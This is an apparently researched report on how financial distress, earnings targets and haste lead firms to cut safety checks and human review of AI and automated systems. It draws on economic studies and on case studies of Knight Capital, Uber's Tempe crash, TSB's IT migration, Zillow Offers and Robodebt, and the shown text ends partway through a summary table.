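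Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of design in *From debt breaches to employee safety* and found the opposite, that employee injuries fell substantially after covenant breaches. The fall was larger when the bank had a good record with its own employees, took fewer risks and had considerable control over the borrower. Both teams found better outcomes where workers had more bargaining power, but their conflicting results leave the effect of lenders on safety unsettled. It may depend on which lender has the power.

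*Creditor Control Rights and Resource Allocation within Firms* (Ersahin, Irani and Le, 2019) used census data on individual business sites. It found that when a breached loan covenant gave lenders more power over a firm, job cuts, lower investment and closures came mainly in side businesses and at less productive sites. If the same holds for AI review, a claims team at the center of an insurer's business would be safer from cuts than a team checking a chatbot in a minor division.

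### Airlines, recalls and service quality

Worker safety is partly a private matter between a firm and its staff. AI errors often hurt customers, so studies of the products and services customers receive may be a closer comparison. Airlines are studied most often because American carriers publish detailed financial accounts and must report their accidents.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that low profits in one year predicted more accidents in the next, particularly at smaller carriers, after allowing for the number and length of flights. Dionne, Gagné and colleagues (1997), in *Debt, moral hazard and airline safety*, examined debt as well as profitability. According to Cohn and Wardlaw's summary, accidents were more likely when profit margins were low, but debt mattered only at airlines whose debts exceeded their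 assets. Those airlines were much closer to real distress than the firms with ordinary leverage in most other studies.

All such results are fragile because accidents are rare. The airlines in Rose's sample had about three per million departures in the early 1980s. Earlier studies with fewer years of data had found little connection between finances and accidents, and Rose argues that they were too small to detect one. Talley and Bossert (1990) found that profits were related to maintenance spending, but that maintenance spending was not significantly related to accidents. If so, an airline can cut precautions for some time without a visible increase in accidents. Firms that cut AI review may likewise see no increase in serious errors for some time, especially if such errors are rare.

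Results are clearer for more frequent failures, such as lost baggage and late flights. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2011) examined both and found that service got worse when airlines were in financial distress, but was better in formal bankruptcy than in distress. A likely reason is that American bankruptcy law lets a firm stop paying many of its old debts while it reorganizes, which frees cash for operations. Precautions may therefore be most at risk in the months before a filing, when the firm is still trying to pay everyone.

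Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 2014 working paper on firms outside the airline industry, in which Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam found that firms with more debt were more likely to recall products. Recalls are an imperfect measure because a company must first notice a defect and admit it, so a firm that has cut its quality checks may recall fewer products, at least at first.

Not every study finds that safety declines as finances worsen. Madsen's study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The riskiest airlines were those close to their profit goals, which looks more like earnings pressure than distress. Golbe and Filer also mention Feinstein's (1989) study of nuclear plants,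 which found that the owners' bond ratings had no detectable effect on safety.

### Accounting controls and fuel hedges

The studies above measure harm and infer that someone cut a precaution. A few others examine precautions directly, and the ones most relevant to human review of AI concern accounting. Companies employ people to check entries, reconcile accounts and approve payments, and American listed firms must disclose serious gaps in these controls. *Determinants of Weaknesses in Internal Control over Financial Reporting* (Doyle, Ge and McVay, 2007) found that firms with such gaps tended to be financially weaker than others.

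This work closely resembles AI review, since in both a person checks a process that is usually right. But the firms with gaps in their controls also tended to be smaller, younger, faster growing or reorganizing. A young firm may never have built good controls. The finding therefore shows that weak finances and weak checking occur together, but not that firms drop checks when money runs out.

*Dynamic Risk Management* (Rampini, Sufi and Viswanathan, 2014) comes closer to showing that firms give up protection as their finances worsen. Airlines can *hedge*, or sign contracts that protect them if fuel prices rise. Expensive fuel is most dangerous to an airline near distress, yet airlines hedged less as distress approached. Hedging ties up cash or collateral, and a struggling airline needs both to keep flying. Human review of AI also uses cash that a struggling firm needs elsewhere.

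### Caution near distress, and haste in a boom

Gilje (2016), in *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?*, found that oil and gas companies took less investment risk as they neared financial distress, contrary to the theory that owners will gamble with their lenders' money. These companies can choose between drilling in unexplored areas and drilling where they already know there is oil.

This is good evidence against deliberate gambling, but weaker evidence about review. Exploration is risky and slow to bring in money, so a firm that gives it up both saves cash and lowers its risk. Dropping review saves cash but raises risk. The airlines that stopped hedging faced the same trade-off and chose to save cash. Both results would make sense if firms in trouble cut whatever doesn't bring in money soon, with little regard for the effect on their risk.

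In mining, by contrast, safety gets worse when business is good. According to Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says*, Kerwin Charles of Yale and colleagues found that a 1 percent increase in a mineral's price raised serious injuries and deaths by 0.15 percent and safety violations by 0.13 percent. At that rate, a 50 percent price rise would mean about 7 percent more serious injuries. The mines were presumably earning more, so a lack of money can't explain the harm.

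Cohn and Wardlaw's oil test suggests how both findings could be true. A high price brings a mine more cash, but it also makes each hour of stopped production more expensive. The non-oil workplaces in the test got only the extra cash, and their injuries fell. In the mines, the cost of stopping seems to have outweighed the benefit of the cash. The test included only 19 oil producers, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

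Human review of AI output can also slow production, since a firm earns nothing from a case until someone approves it. A firm with many new customers might remove the review to keep up, while a firm with few customers and large debts might remove it to save wages. Healthy firms are therefore a poor baseline during a boom. If distressed firms and booming firms both cut review by a third, a comparison between them would show no effect of distress.

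### AI investment and losses at banks

*AI and Operational Losses* (McLemore and Mihov, 2025) connects AI to measured losses at 36 large American banks from 2010 to 2018. Together, these banks held about 82 percent of the industry's assets. The study uses confidential reports to the Federal Reserve on 259,408 *operational losses*, which are losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and similar events rather than from bad loans or bad trades.

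They measured AI investment by the share of a bank's employees with AI skills, which they took from a database of résumés. Banks with a share one standard deviation higher had operational losses 24 percent higher, or about $12 million more a quarter for the median bank in the sample. The extra losses came from fraud by outsiders, failures toward clients and breakdowns of computer systems. Very large losses were also more frequent.

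A bank with many losses might hire AI staff to reduce them, which would reverse cause and effect. To address this, McLemore and Mihov used the universities where each bank already recruited in 2010. Some of these universities happened to be strong in AI research, so banks with ties to them could hire AI specialists more easily when demand rose. Those banks hired more AI staff and then had higher losses. The method is sensible, but each bank has only one set of university ties, so the result depends on differences among 36 banks. Banks that recruited from leading research universities may have differed in other ways that the study's many controls missed.

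Losses rose temporarily about a year after a bank expanded its AI staff. McLemore and Mihov think adjustment problems, such as connecting new systems to old ones, probably caused the increase. They mention that errors could take longer to discover with less human oversight, but they did not measure oversight. Their data also end before banks began using AI agents or chatbots built on large language models.

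McLemore and Mihov found that AI investment was associated with smaller extra losses at banks whose risk managers were stronger and more independent, as measured by an index. The index covered only 17 of the 36 banks and ended in 2013, so they assumed that each bank's score stayed the same for the next five years.

They did not test whether the losses were worse at financially weak banks. They adjusted for profitability and leverage, which removes the average effect of weak finances but does not show whether AI does more damage at weaker banks. They note that the effect could go either way, because profitable banks can afford more risk management but their senior managers may be more willing to overlook failures of control. A direct test would compare the effect of AI hiring at strong and weak banks, though these 36 might not suit it, since few large American banks were close to failure in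 those years.

### From injuries and accidents to AI review

The mechanism behind the safety results seems likely to apply to AI review, since few firms know how much money their reviewers save and budgets show only what reviewers cost. If a firm cuts jobs after breaking a debt covenant, it could also weaken oversight without intending to, because fewer reviewers would have to handle the same number of cases.

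The size of the effect does not carry over to AI oversight, where it could be larger or smaller. Employers pay for many injuries themselves through insurance premiums, lost work and higher wages for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the firm about $99,000, though they advise readers to treat the figure with caution. If firms short of cash cut spending on safety despite such costs, they should be even more willing to cut spending on human review of AI decisions when the losses fall on customers or patients. Workers also know when they are injured, and the law requires their employer to record the injury, but someone whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake.

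The link between debt and injuries was about 50 percent stronger in industries with a lot of physical equipment, so some of the extra injuries may have come from worn-out machines rather than from less training or supervision. AI review happens mostly in offices and consists almost entirely of people's time. It may respond differently to a shortage of cash, because a firm can cut a reviewer's hours within weeks rather than the years it takes a machine to wear out.

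A firm that cuts human review may replace it, usually with *automated evaluation*, in which software tests an AI system's output without a person judging each result. If the software catches as many errors as the reviewers did, human oversight will shrink while harm stays the same. Injury and accident rates would not show this change, nor would the bank losses that McLemore and Mihov studied.

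## Earnings targets and share prices as a source of pressure

A firm with plenty of cash can still have a reason to cut human review. Stock analysts publish forecasts of a listed company's profit per share, and investors may punish even a narrow miss. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), accounting professors Caskey and Ozel give the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22 percent when it missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent.

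Suppose a firm has 100 million shares and analysts expect a profit of 50 cents on each. At the start of the quarter, its managers expect 49 cents. The one-cent shortfall comes to $1 million. Ignoring tax, the firm can close the gap by letting go 40 contract reviewers who each cost $25,000 a quarter.

### Spending that investors cannot see

A reviewer's wages reduce profit in the quarter when the reviewer works, whereas accountants spread the cost of a machine over its life. A $1 million machine that lasts ten years lowers profit by only $25,000 a quarter, so not buying it helps a firm that is short of cash much more than one trying to meet an earnings forecast. Earnings pressure should therefore lead firms to cut staff time, including the time spent reviewing AI, more than equipment. This applies less clearly to testing before launch, because American accounting rules let firms treat some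 of it as a cost of building software and spread that cost over several years.

Outsiders also have trouble seeing cuts to human review, because a listed firm usually reports reviewers' wages inside a broad category such as administrative expenses. An investor who notices lower costs can't tell whether the firm became more efficient or stopped checking its AI's work. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) makes this argument about safety spending, which it describes as harder to track than spending on research or equipment and so easier to cut.

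*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) reports a late 2003 survey of 401 financial executives about what their company might do if it seemed likely to miss an earnings target. About 80 percent said it would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said it would delay a new project even at a small sacrifice in value. Only 8 percent said it would change accounting assumptions. One finance chief explained that auditors can question a firm's accounting but can't readily challenge ordinary business decisions. The Enron and WorldCom scandals were recent, so executives may have been unusually reluctant to admit to accounting tricks. The survey also didn't ask about safety or checking.

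Among the firms surveyed, loss-making ones were about as willing as profitable ones to cut discretionary spending (83 and 79 percent), and heavily indebted firms were no more willing than others. But 71 percent of loss-making firms would delay a worthwhile project, compared with 51 percent of profitable ones. Firms with weak credit ratings also chose delay more often than those with strong ratings. If AI oversight follows the same pattern, weak finances would threaten a planned testing program more than an existing review team.

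Earnings pressure and distress can also overlap. A loan covenant may require a minimum level of profit, so a firm near that level has to satisfy its lender as well as its shareholders. Among loss-making firms, 37 percent cited avoiding a covenant breach as a reason to meet earnings targets, compared with 23 percent of profitable firms.

### Injuries near the target

Caskey and Ozel looked for the effects of this pressure in workplace injury records in *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (2017). According to the public health blog The Pump Handle, their sample contained 35,350 yearly records from individual workplaces at 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. They separated firms that met the analysts' forecast or beat it by no more than two cents a share from firms that beat it by more, just missed it or missed it by a lot.

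Injury rates were about 12 percent higher at the firms that met or just beat the forecast, with estimates ranging from 5 to 15 percent. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives median rates of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees a year at these firms and 3.69 at the rest.

The extra injuries coincided with higher employee output, which suggests that employees worked faster or longer, and with lower discretionary spending than expected. Caskey and Ozel take the lower spending as a sign of cuts to oversight and training, but discretionary spending is a crude measure of such cuts because it covers much more than safety.

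Firms that clearly missed their forecasts had fewer injuries than firms that narrowly met them, which suggests that poor results alone don't make workplaces dangerous. Trimming the training budget can make up a shortfall of one cent but not one of 30 cents, so managers far below the target have less reason to do it.

However, a company can miss a forecast by a wide margin without being in financial distress, and it can beat a low one when it is nearly insolvent. The study therefore shows that something other than poor results matters, but it doesn't rule out a separate effect of distress. It also excludes financial firms, including the banks and insurers that use AI to make decisions about customers.

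The firms that landed near the target were not a random sample. Some probably got there by cutting costs. Others may have cut just as much and still missed, which would make the measured effect too small. A surge in orders could bias the result the other way, because it would help a firm reach its target and also tire its workers.

The survey of executives supports only part of the idea that pressure peaks near the target. Graham and colleagues described a project with a 16 percent return at a firm whose capital cost 12 percent, and asked how likely the firm was to go ahead. The average answer was 80 percent if the firm would still meet its forecast, but 59 percent if the project would cause a ten-cent miss. For a firm already 50 cents short, the average fell to 52 percent, which surprised Graham and colleagues. If pressure peaked near the target, the average should have risen again, since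 the target was already out of reach.

Airline accidents fit the pattern better. In Madsen's study of American carriers, the likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction. The data included 915 accidents, some as minor as a baggage cart hitting a plane, and the same pattern appeared in 5,829 less serious incidents. The goals seem to reflect each airline's own recent results, not analysts' forecasts, so a target may create pressure even without a share price to defend. Madsen told BYU News that people probably don't decide to cut safety spending to reach a target, but unknowingly take more risks when a goal is close. A manager could also reduce human review of AI output without realizing it, for instance by asking a team to clear its backlog before the quarter ends.

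A loss of money may do more damage when a firm is also near its earnings target. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* used changes in state tax rates, which affect a factory on one side of a border but not a similar one on the other. Injury rates rose by about 6 percent in the year after a tax increase, and the effect was stronger at firms that barely met their forecasts. But higher taxes reduce both cash and reported profit, so the study can't fully separate the effect of having less cash from the pressure to meet forecasts. Tax cuts were not followed by a matching fall in injuries, unlike the 2004 tax windfall that Cohn and Wardlaw studied.

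Research on other kinds of harm gives similar results. According to UCLA Anderson Review, firms that just met forecasts were nearly 14 percent more likely to underpay workers illegally, and American firms near their targets released 15 percent more toxic substances. Pollution is the closer parallel to AI errors, since much of the harm falls on people outside the firm. Another study found that workplaces within easy reach of headquarters normally had fewer violations than distant ones, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet forecasts. Closer supervision by headquarters may therefore fail to protect human review of AI in the quarters when that review is most at risk.

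### Buyouts and analysts

In a private equity buyout, an investment firm buys a company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. If the company was listed, the buyout frees it from quarterly forecasts but leaves it with more debt. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) compared workplaces of 244 listed companies before and after buyouts with similar workplaces at other companies. After the buyouts, injury rates fell by 11 to 15 percent of their earlier average. The decline began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth.

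Injuries fell after buyouts even though buyouts add debt, which is hard to reconcile with any theory in which debt is the main danger. They fell less after buyouts with more borrowing, in line with Cohn and Wardlaw's results on leverage, but something else outweighed the effect of the debt. One possible explanation is relief from earnings pressure, because injuries fell more at companies that many analysts had followed or whose shareholders had traded frequently. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues presented this pattern as evidence that relief from market pressure explained the fall. By 2020 they called such conclusions speculative, since these companies may have differed in other ways.

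Executives whom Cohn and colleagues interviewed pointed to closer monitoring and a return to the company's core business. The new owners also benefited from a good safety record. Companies whose injury rates fell more were more likely to go public again, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity firm to sell.

Evidence from coal mines suggests that the stock market is a source of pressure. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that safety got worse when listed companies owned the mines, mainly where productivity rose most.

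The buyout results may not apply to human review of AI output, though. Job cuts after buyouts came mainly at workplaces with few injuries, which Cohn and colleagues take as a sign that the new owners removed surplus back-office staff. People who check AI output usually work in the back office, so a buyout could reduce their numbers even as it makes the company's warehouses safer.

Analysts' forecasts create the pressure, but analysts may also protect safety. In *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018) found that moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of analyst coverage was associated with an injury rate 16 percent below average. When companies lost analysts because brokerage firms closed or merged, injuries rose by 33 percent relative to similar workplaces. That increase looks too large to take at face value, because a company usually loses only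 one analyst when a brokerage closes, but its direction agrees with the main result.

The benefit remained after Bradley and colleagues controlled for whether a firm had just met its forecast, so both effects could be real. A firm that many analysts follow may be safer in general and still cut corners in a quarter when it is one cent short of its forecast. Managers discuss safety on calls with analysts, but analysts can ask only about problems they know about, and there is no public record of wrongful denials by an insurer's AI comparable to injury logs. Analysts may therefore add to the pressure on human review of AI decisions without doing much to monitor it.

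### AI investment and job cuts

Companies that have spent heavily on AI are also under pressure to show that the money was worth it. RTÉ's *Why AI's business problems will be bad news for Irish jobs* cites a survey in which 61 percent of chief executives reported growing pressure to show returns on AI. In another survey, from late 2025, only 14 percent of finance chiefs saw a clear, measurable impact. Cutting jobs is a quick way to produce a saving that investors can see.

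*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on hundreds of announcements by listed American companies over five years. As announcements of AI investment became more frequent, so did announcements of job cuts that companies attributed to AI. Some companies cut jobs first to free money for later AI spending. Ma, a business professor, concludes that many managers treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy. But both kinds of announcement could also have increased because AI became more common and fashionable. Companies with falling sales may also prefer to blame AI for their layoffs.

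The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero, although shares in the payments company Block jumped. This weakens the idea that managers can reliably raise the share price by replacing people with AI. It is weaker evidence against earnings pressure, because investors may already have expected the cuts, and a firm that kept its staff might have missed its forecast and its shares might have fallen.

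The research counts announcements, not job titles, so it doesn't show whether the lost jobs involved oversight. Some may have belonged to people who formally reviewed AI output, and others to clerks whose work the AI took over and who used to notice odd cases, though this was not an official duty. Many probably involved neither kind of checking. Researchers might be able to count reviewers before and after a layoff using résumé databases, which McLemore and Mihov used to count AI specialists at banks, but job titles would often be too vague.

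### The fall in AI shares in late 2026

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, was on track to close at least 10 percent below its October 6 record, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). Investors already doubted whether AI spending would pay off, and they feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

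The worst losses were at companies that supply AI or its equipment. On November 5 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD fell by about 9 and 15 percent, while Microsoft and Amazon, which both supply and use AI, fell by only 2 to 2.5 percent. CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, had lost at least half their value since the October record. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default was the highest ever, a sign of possible distress at a supplier. But a fall in CoreWeave's shares does not reduce the budget of an insurer that uses AI, and the people who check that insurer's AI decisions work for the insurer or its contractors.

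Most other companies were doing better than the headlines suggested. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, gives the biggest ones the most weight. Sohn (2026) calculates in *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker* that the index fell by about 1 percent in October, but that an investor with equal amounts of money in all 500 companies would have gained about 5 percent.

The trouble spread for a time. In the week ending November 20, the S&P 500 lost 8.6 percent and no sector rose, according to the newsletter Der Stieg's *Beneath the Index* (2026). By December 4 the index had recovered more than half of that loss, even after falling 1.5 percent that day. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reported that technology shares fell more than 3.8 percent that day. But more companies in the index rose than fell, according to the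 Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), which described company profits as generally good.

Firms outside technology that deploy AI had a frightening week in November, but not the long decline that hit AI suppliers. Higher interest rates could affect them more. In early December, the US government was paying about 5 percent to borrow for ten years, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise its main rate again within days. A hospital chain or retailer renewing its loans would have to pay more interest whatever happened to Nvidia's shares, as would a private company with no share price.

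## Five investigated failures of automated systems

Studies of thousands of workplaces can show that injuries rise with debt, but not who dropped a particular check or why. Investigators of a single failure can read internal documents and interview staff to find out. The five failures here all involved automated systems, though some of the systems were ordinary software rather than AI, and one system belonged to a government rather than a firm.

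### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10 percent of all trading in American shares. It had made a profit in 2011 and showed no sign of financial distress.

On July 3, 2012, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, which was due to start on August 1. To prepare for it, Knight wrote new code for its router, the system that sends orders to exchanges. Technicians began copying the code to the router's eight servers on July 27, but one technician missed a server. According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), no second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check. Other groups at Knight did have written procedures for installing code. Knight had apparently never required such a check for the router,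 so it doesn't seem to have removed one to save money.

The missed server still held an old program called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped when it had traded enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and never retested Power Peg without it. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. When the market opened on August 1, that server began sending orders and did not stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million.

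Knight's staff were overseeing the system, but they lacked the information to do it well. Before the market opened, the firm's computers sent them 97 emails mentioning an error in Power Peg, but staff generally didn't read messages of that type. After the opening, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen raised no alarm, didn't display the limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

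The SEC blamed Knight's lack of a second check, automatic limits on its total exposure, and guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A rule in force since 2011 already required brokers to control such risks and their chief executives to certify each year that the controls complied. Knight's compliance staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what was missing. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

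The SEC did not blame the failure on a shortage of money, and cost is an unlikely explanation. A second technician might have needed an hour to compare eight servers, which even a nearly bankrupt firm could afford. Knight's managers don't seem to have weighed this check against its cost. Knight may have rushed, since the program launched four weeks after its approval, but the SEC did not blame haste either.

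Knight's financial trouble came after the loss, which left it with too little capital. In July 2013 its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO. A researcher who compared brokers' finances and controls at the end of 2012 would have found that Knight was weak in both, and might have wrongly concluded that the weak finances came first.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

Uber was losing billions of dollars a year when one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. But investors were still giving it new money, and its self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people. The division built the system and operated the cars, so Uber was both the developer and the deployer.

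At first, each Uber test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to one person. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber explained that a new tablet had made it easier to record events and that using one operator per car let the company run more test cars. Uber's stated aim was therefore to expand testing rather than cut wages, but the two are hard to separate because the same staff can cover twice as many hours of driving if they work alone.

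On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Volvo operated by Uber was traveling at 45 miles per hour when it detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before hitting her. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, partly to avoid reacting to false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

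That left the operator as the last safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could have prevented the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risks, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to address *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. The NTSB also found that the change to one operator gave that person more to do and removed a safeguard.

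Cameras inside Uber's cars showed that operators were not always watching the road, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. When they did, usually after someone reported a problem, they found violations. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and fired nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

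The NTSB did not mention financial pressure in its findings. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed cameras that alerted a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. Uber could evidently afford a second operator, although by then it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, which presumably required far fewer people.

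### TSB's computer migration, 2018

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, was profitable but depended on computer systems belonging to its former owner, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of Sabadell's system. According to the *Final Notice* (2022) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), a bank regulator, Sabadell expected the move to save about £160 million a year. TSB also hoped to free capital that the PRA made it hold because it relied on a rival's computers. The project had financial motives, but TSB was not in distress.

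The main safeguard was testing by TSB's staff and suppliers. Planners first chose a date for the move, November 2017, and worked backward from it. By July 2017 testing was months late, and the PRA warned that the amount of work left "could put pressure on TSB to cut corners". In September, almost a month before its board approved a new plan, TSB postponed the move and announced that it would happen in early 2018.

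The new plan was optimistic too. That September, consultants had estimated that staff would need 33 more weeks to finish testing whether the system did what the bank needed, or 23 with a shorter list of tests. The plan included slightly more tests than the shorter list but scheduled nearly all of them to finish by the end of December.

When the work fell behind again, TSB ran out of time for a separate phase of *regression testing*, which means repeating earlier tests to see whether later changes have broken anything. It did some of this testing alongside other work instead. TSB also accepted its supplier's proposal to test only one of its two data centers for how the system handled large numbers of users. Staff made that decision informally and didn't record it or report it to the committee in charge of testing.

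The last checkpoint was a board meeting on April 18, 2018. The directors had a 972-page memo, dated four days earlier, that recommended going ahead. The supplier had delivered the final results of the high-volume tests only the afternoon before the meeting. Eight essential functions still had to pass testing or needed a workaround, and four of the twelve departments had not confirmed they were ready. The board approved the move on condition that staff resolve these problems.

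TSB moved its customers over the following weekend, with practically no way to return to the old system. The data arrived intact, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems all had serious failures. Some customers couldn't log in because of errors in how the two data centers worked together, which the missing test might have revealed. *TSB board ‘lacked common sense’ in lead-up to IT meltdown* (Williams, 2019) reported that two million people lost access to their accounts. City AM's *TSB Bank facing heavy criticism after investigation into IT meltdown* put the bank's 2018 pre-tax loss at more than £105 million and the cost of the failure at over £350 million.

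The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) blamed an overly ambitious timetable, poor testing decisions, weak risk management and too little scrutiny of the supplier. It fined TSB £18.9 million, and the Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank another £29.75 million, according to the Bank of England. In a *Final Notice* (2023), the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, £81,620. Abarca had relied too heavily on a letter in which the supplier said it was confident it was ready, although parts of the letter described intentions rather than finished work.

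TSB's haste is well documented, although the PRA accepted that TSB had always meant to wait until it was ready. The role of the expected savings is less clear, because the PRA described them as a reason for the project but did not find that TSB skipped tests to get them sooner.

The savings would have been a poor reason to hurry. In March the PRA had told TSB that if it missed its spring dates, it would have to wait until at least August. At £160 million a year, waiting from April to August would have postponed savings of about £53 million. A delay that prevented a £350 million failure would have been worth that amount if the failure had at least a 15 percent chance of happening. This estimate is rough because the £160 million was a forecast from 2015 and a delay would have had other costs. TSB's directors also didn't have a reliable estimate of the chance of failure, partly because the bank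 had not finished the tests as planned.

### Zillow Offers, 2021

Zillow, an American property website, used an algorithm to help buy homes, which it then repaired and resold. Zillow also inspected each home in person before making a final offer, according to CNN's *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI* (2021), and analysts helped judge what homes were worth.

In early 2021 this business, Zillow Offers, was earning more than expected. But it was buying too few homes to reach its annual target and was falling behind its main competitor, Opendoor (Parker and Putzier, *What Went Wrong With Zillow?*, Wall Street Journal, 2021). Zillow's chief executive had told investors that the business could bring in up to $20 billion a year within three to five years (Fortune, 2022). The pressure therefore came from a growth target rather than from poor earnings.

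Zillow responded with a plan that staff called Project Ketchup, because the aim was to catch up with Opendoor. People familiar with the plan told the Journal that Zillow offered well above the prices its algorithm and analysts had chosen. The analysts still estimated prices but no longer had the final say, much as naviHealth's case managers kept their jobs but had little freedom to depart from an algorithm. At Zillow, however, managers overruled the algorithm as well as the analysts, so the case is a poor example of a company trusting a machine too much.

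Zillow bought more than 3,800 homes in the second quarter of 2021 and 9,680 in the third, according to Journal figures quoted by the blog Views by the Bay (2021). An employee in southern California said that Zillow was buying 74 percent of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, although executives had wanted 50 to 60 percent. "No one pumped the brakes," the employee told Business Insider, as quoted in Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021). The high acceptance rate should have been a warning, since owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high.

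The housing market then cooled, and Zillow found that it had paid more for many homes than it could sell them for. In November 2021 it wrote down its homes by $304 million, closed its home-buying business and announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

Zillow's chief executive blamed the failure on the difficulty of predicting house prices. But shareholders who sued the company allege that Zillow told investors it had improved its pricing model when it had actually decided to override it, according to a document published by the law firm KTMC (2026). They also allege that the market had reacted well to two good quarters and that executives considered rapid growth and lower costs critical to success. This is the least well established of the five cases, because these allegations are unproven and much of the other evidence comes from unnamed employees.

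Zillow's managers apparently gave up profit on each home to buy more homes, unlike managers who cut spending to meet a profit forecast. Researchers who looked only for firms that just met their profit forecasts could miss this kind of pressure.

### Australia's Robodebt, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare. Government departments can be under heavy pressure to save money, though a national government doesn't face financial distress as a company does. The 2015 budget measure that included the scheme was meant to save about A$1.7 billion over five years.

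Officials had long compared the income that people reported to the welfare agency with their tax records. When the two differed, an officer investigated and could ask an employer for pay records. Robodebt automated much of this work and left people to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips that were several years old. If they didn't reply, the system often calculated a debt by spreading their annual income evenly over the year.

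This method gives wrong answers for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and correctly claims benefits for the second half. The system divides the A$26,000 by the 26 fortnights in the year and treats the result, A$1,000, as the person's income in each one. The person then seems to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while claiming benefits. An officer who checked the payslips would see the mistake at once.

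In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. A later settlement covered about A$1.76 billion in debts that the government had wrongly claimed from about 433,000 people.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 against the legality of averaging income in this way, but the scheme went ahead without a change in the law. The commission criticized the rushed introduction and described public servants going to great lengths to please ministers "on a quest for savings".

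Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of an organization removing human checks to save money. It also least resembles the situation of a company near bankruptcy, because the government could have borrowed to pay the officers. But once the savings were in the budget, bringing the officers back would have meant finding the money elsewhere. A company that has promised investors savings from AI could face a similar problem if it wanted to rehire its reviewers.

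### Documented causes and missing cases

The table shows which kinds of pressure the evidence supports as causes of each failure. "Haste" includes expanding faster than a firm can provide people to oversee its systems.

| Case | Financial distress | Earnings or budget pressure | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | None documented | None documented | None documented, though the launch date was close |
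| Uber | None documented | None documented | Partly: Uber wanted to run more test cars |
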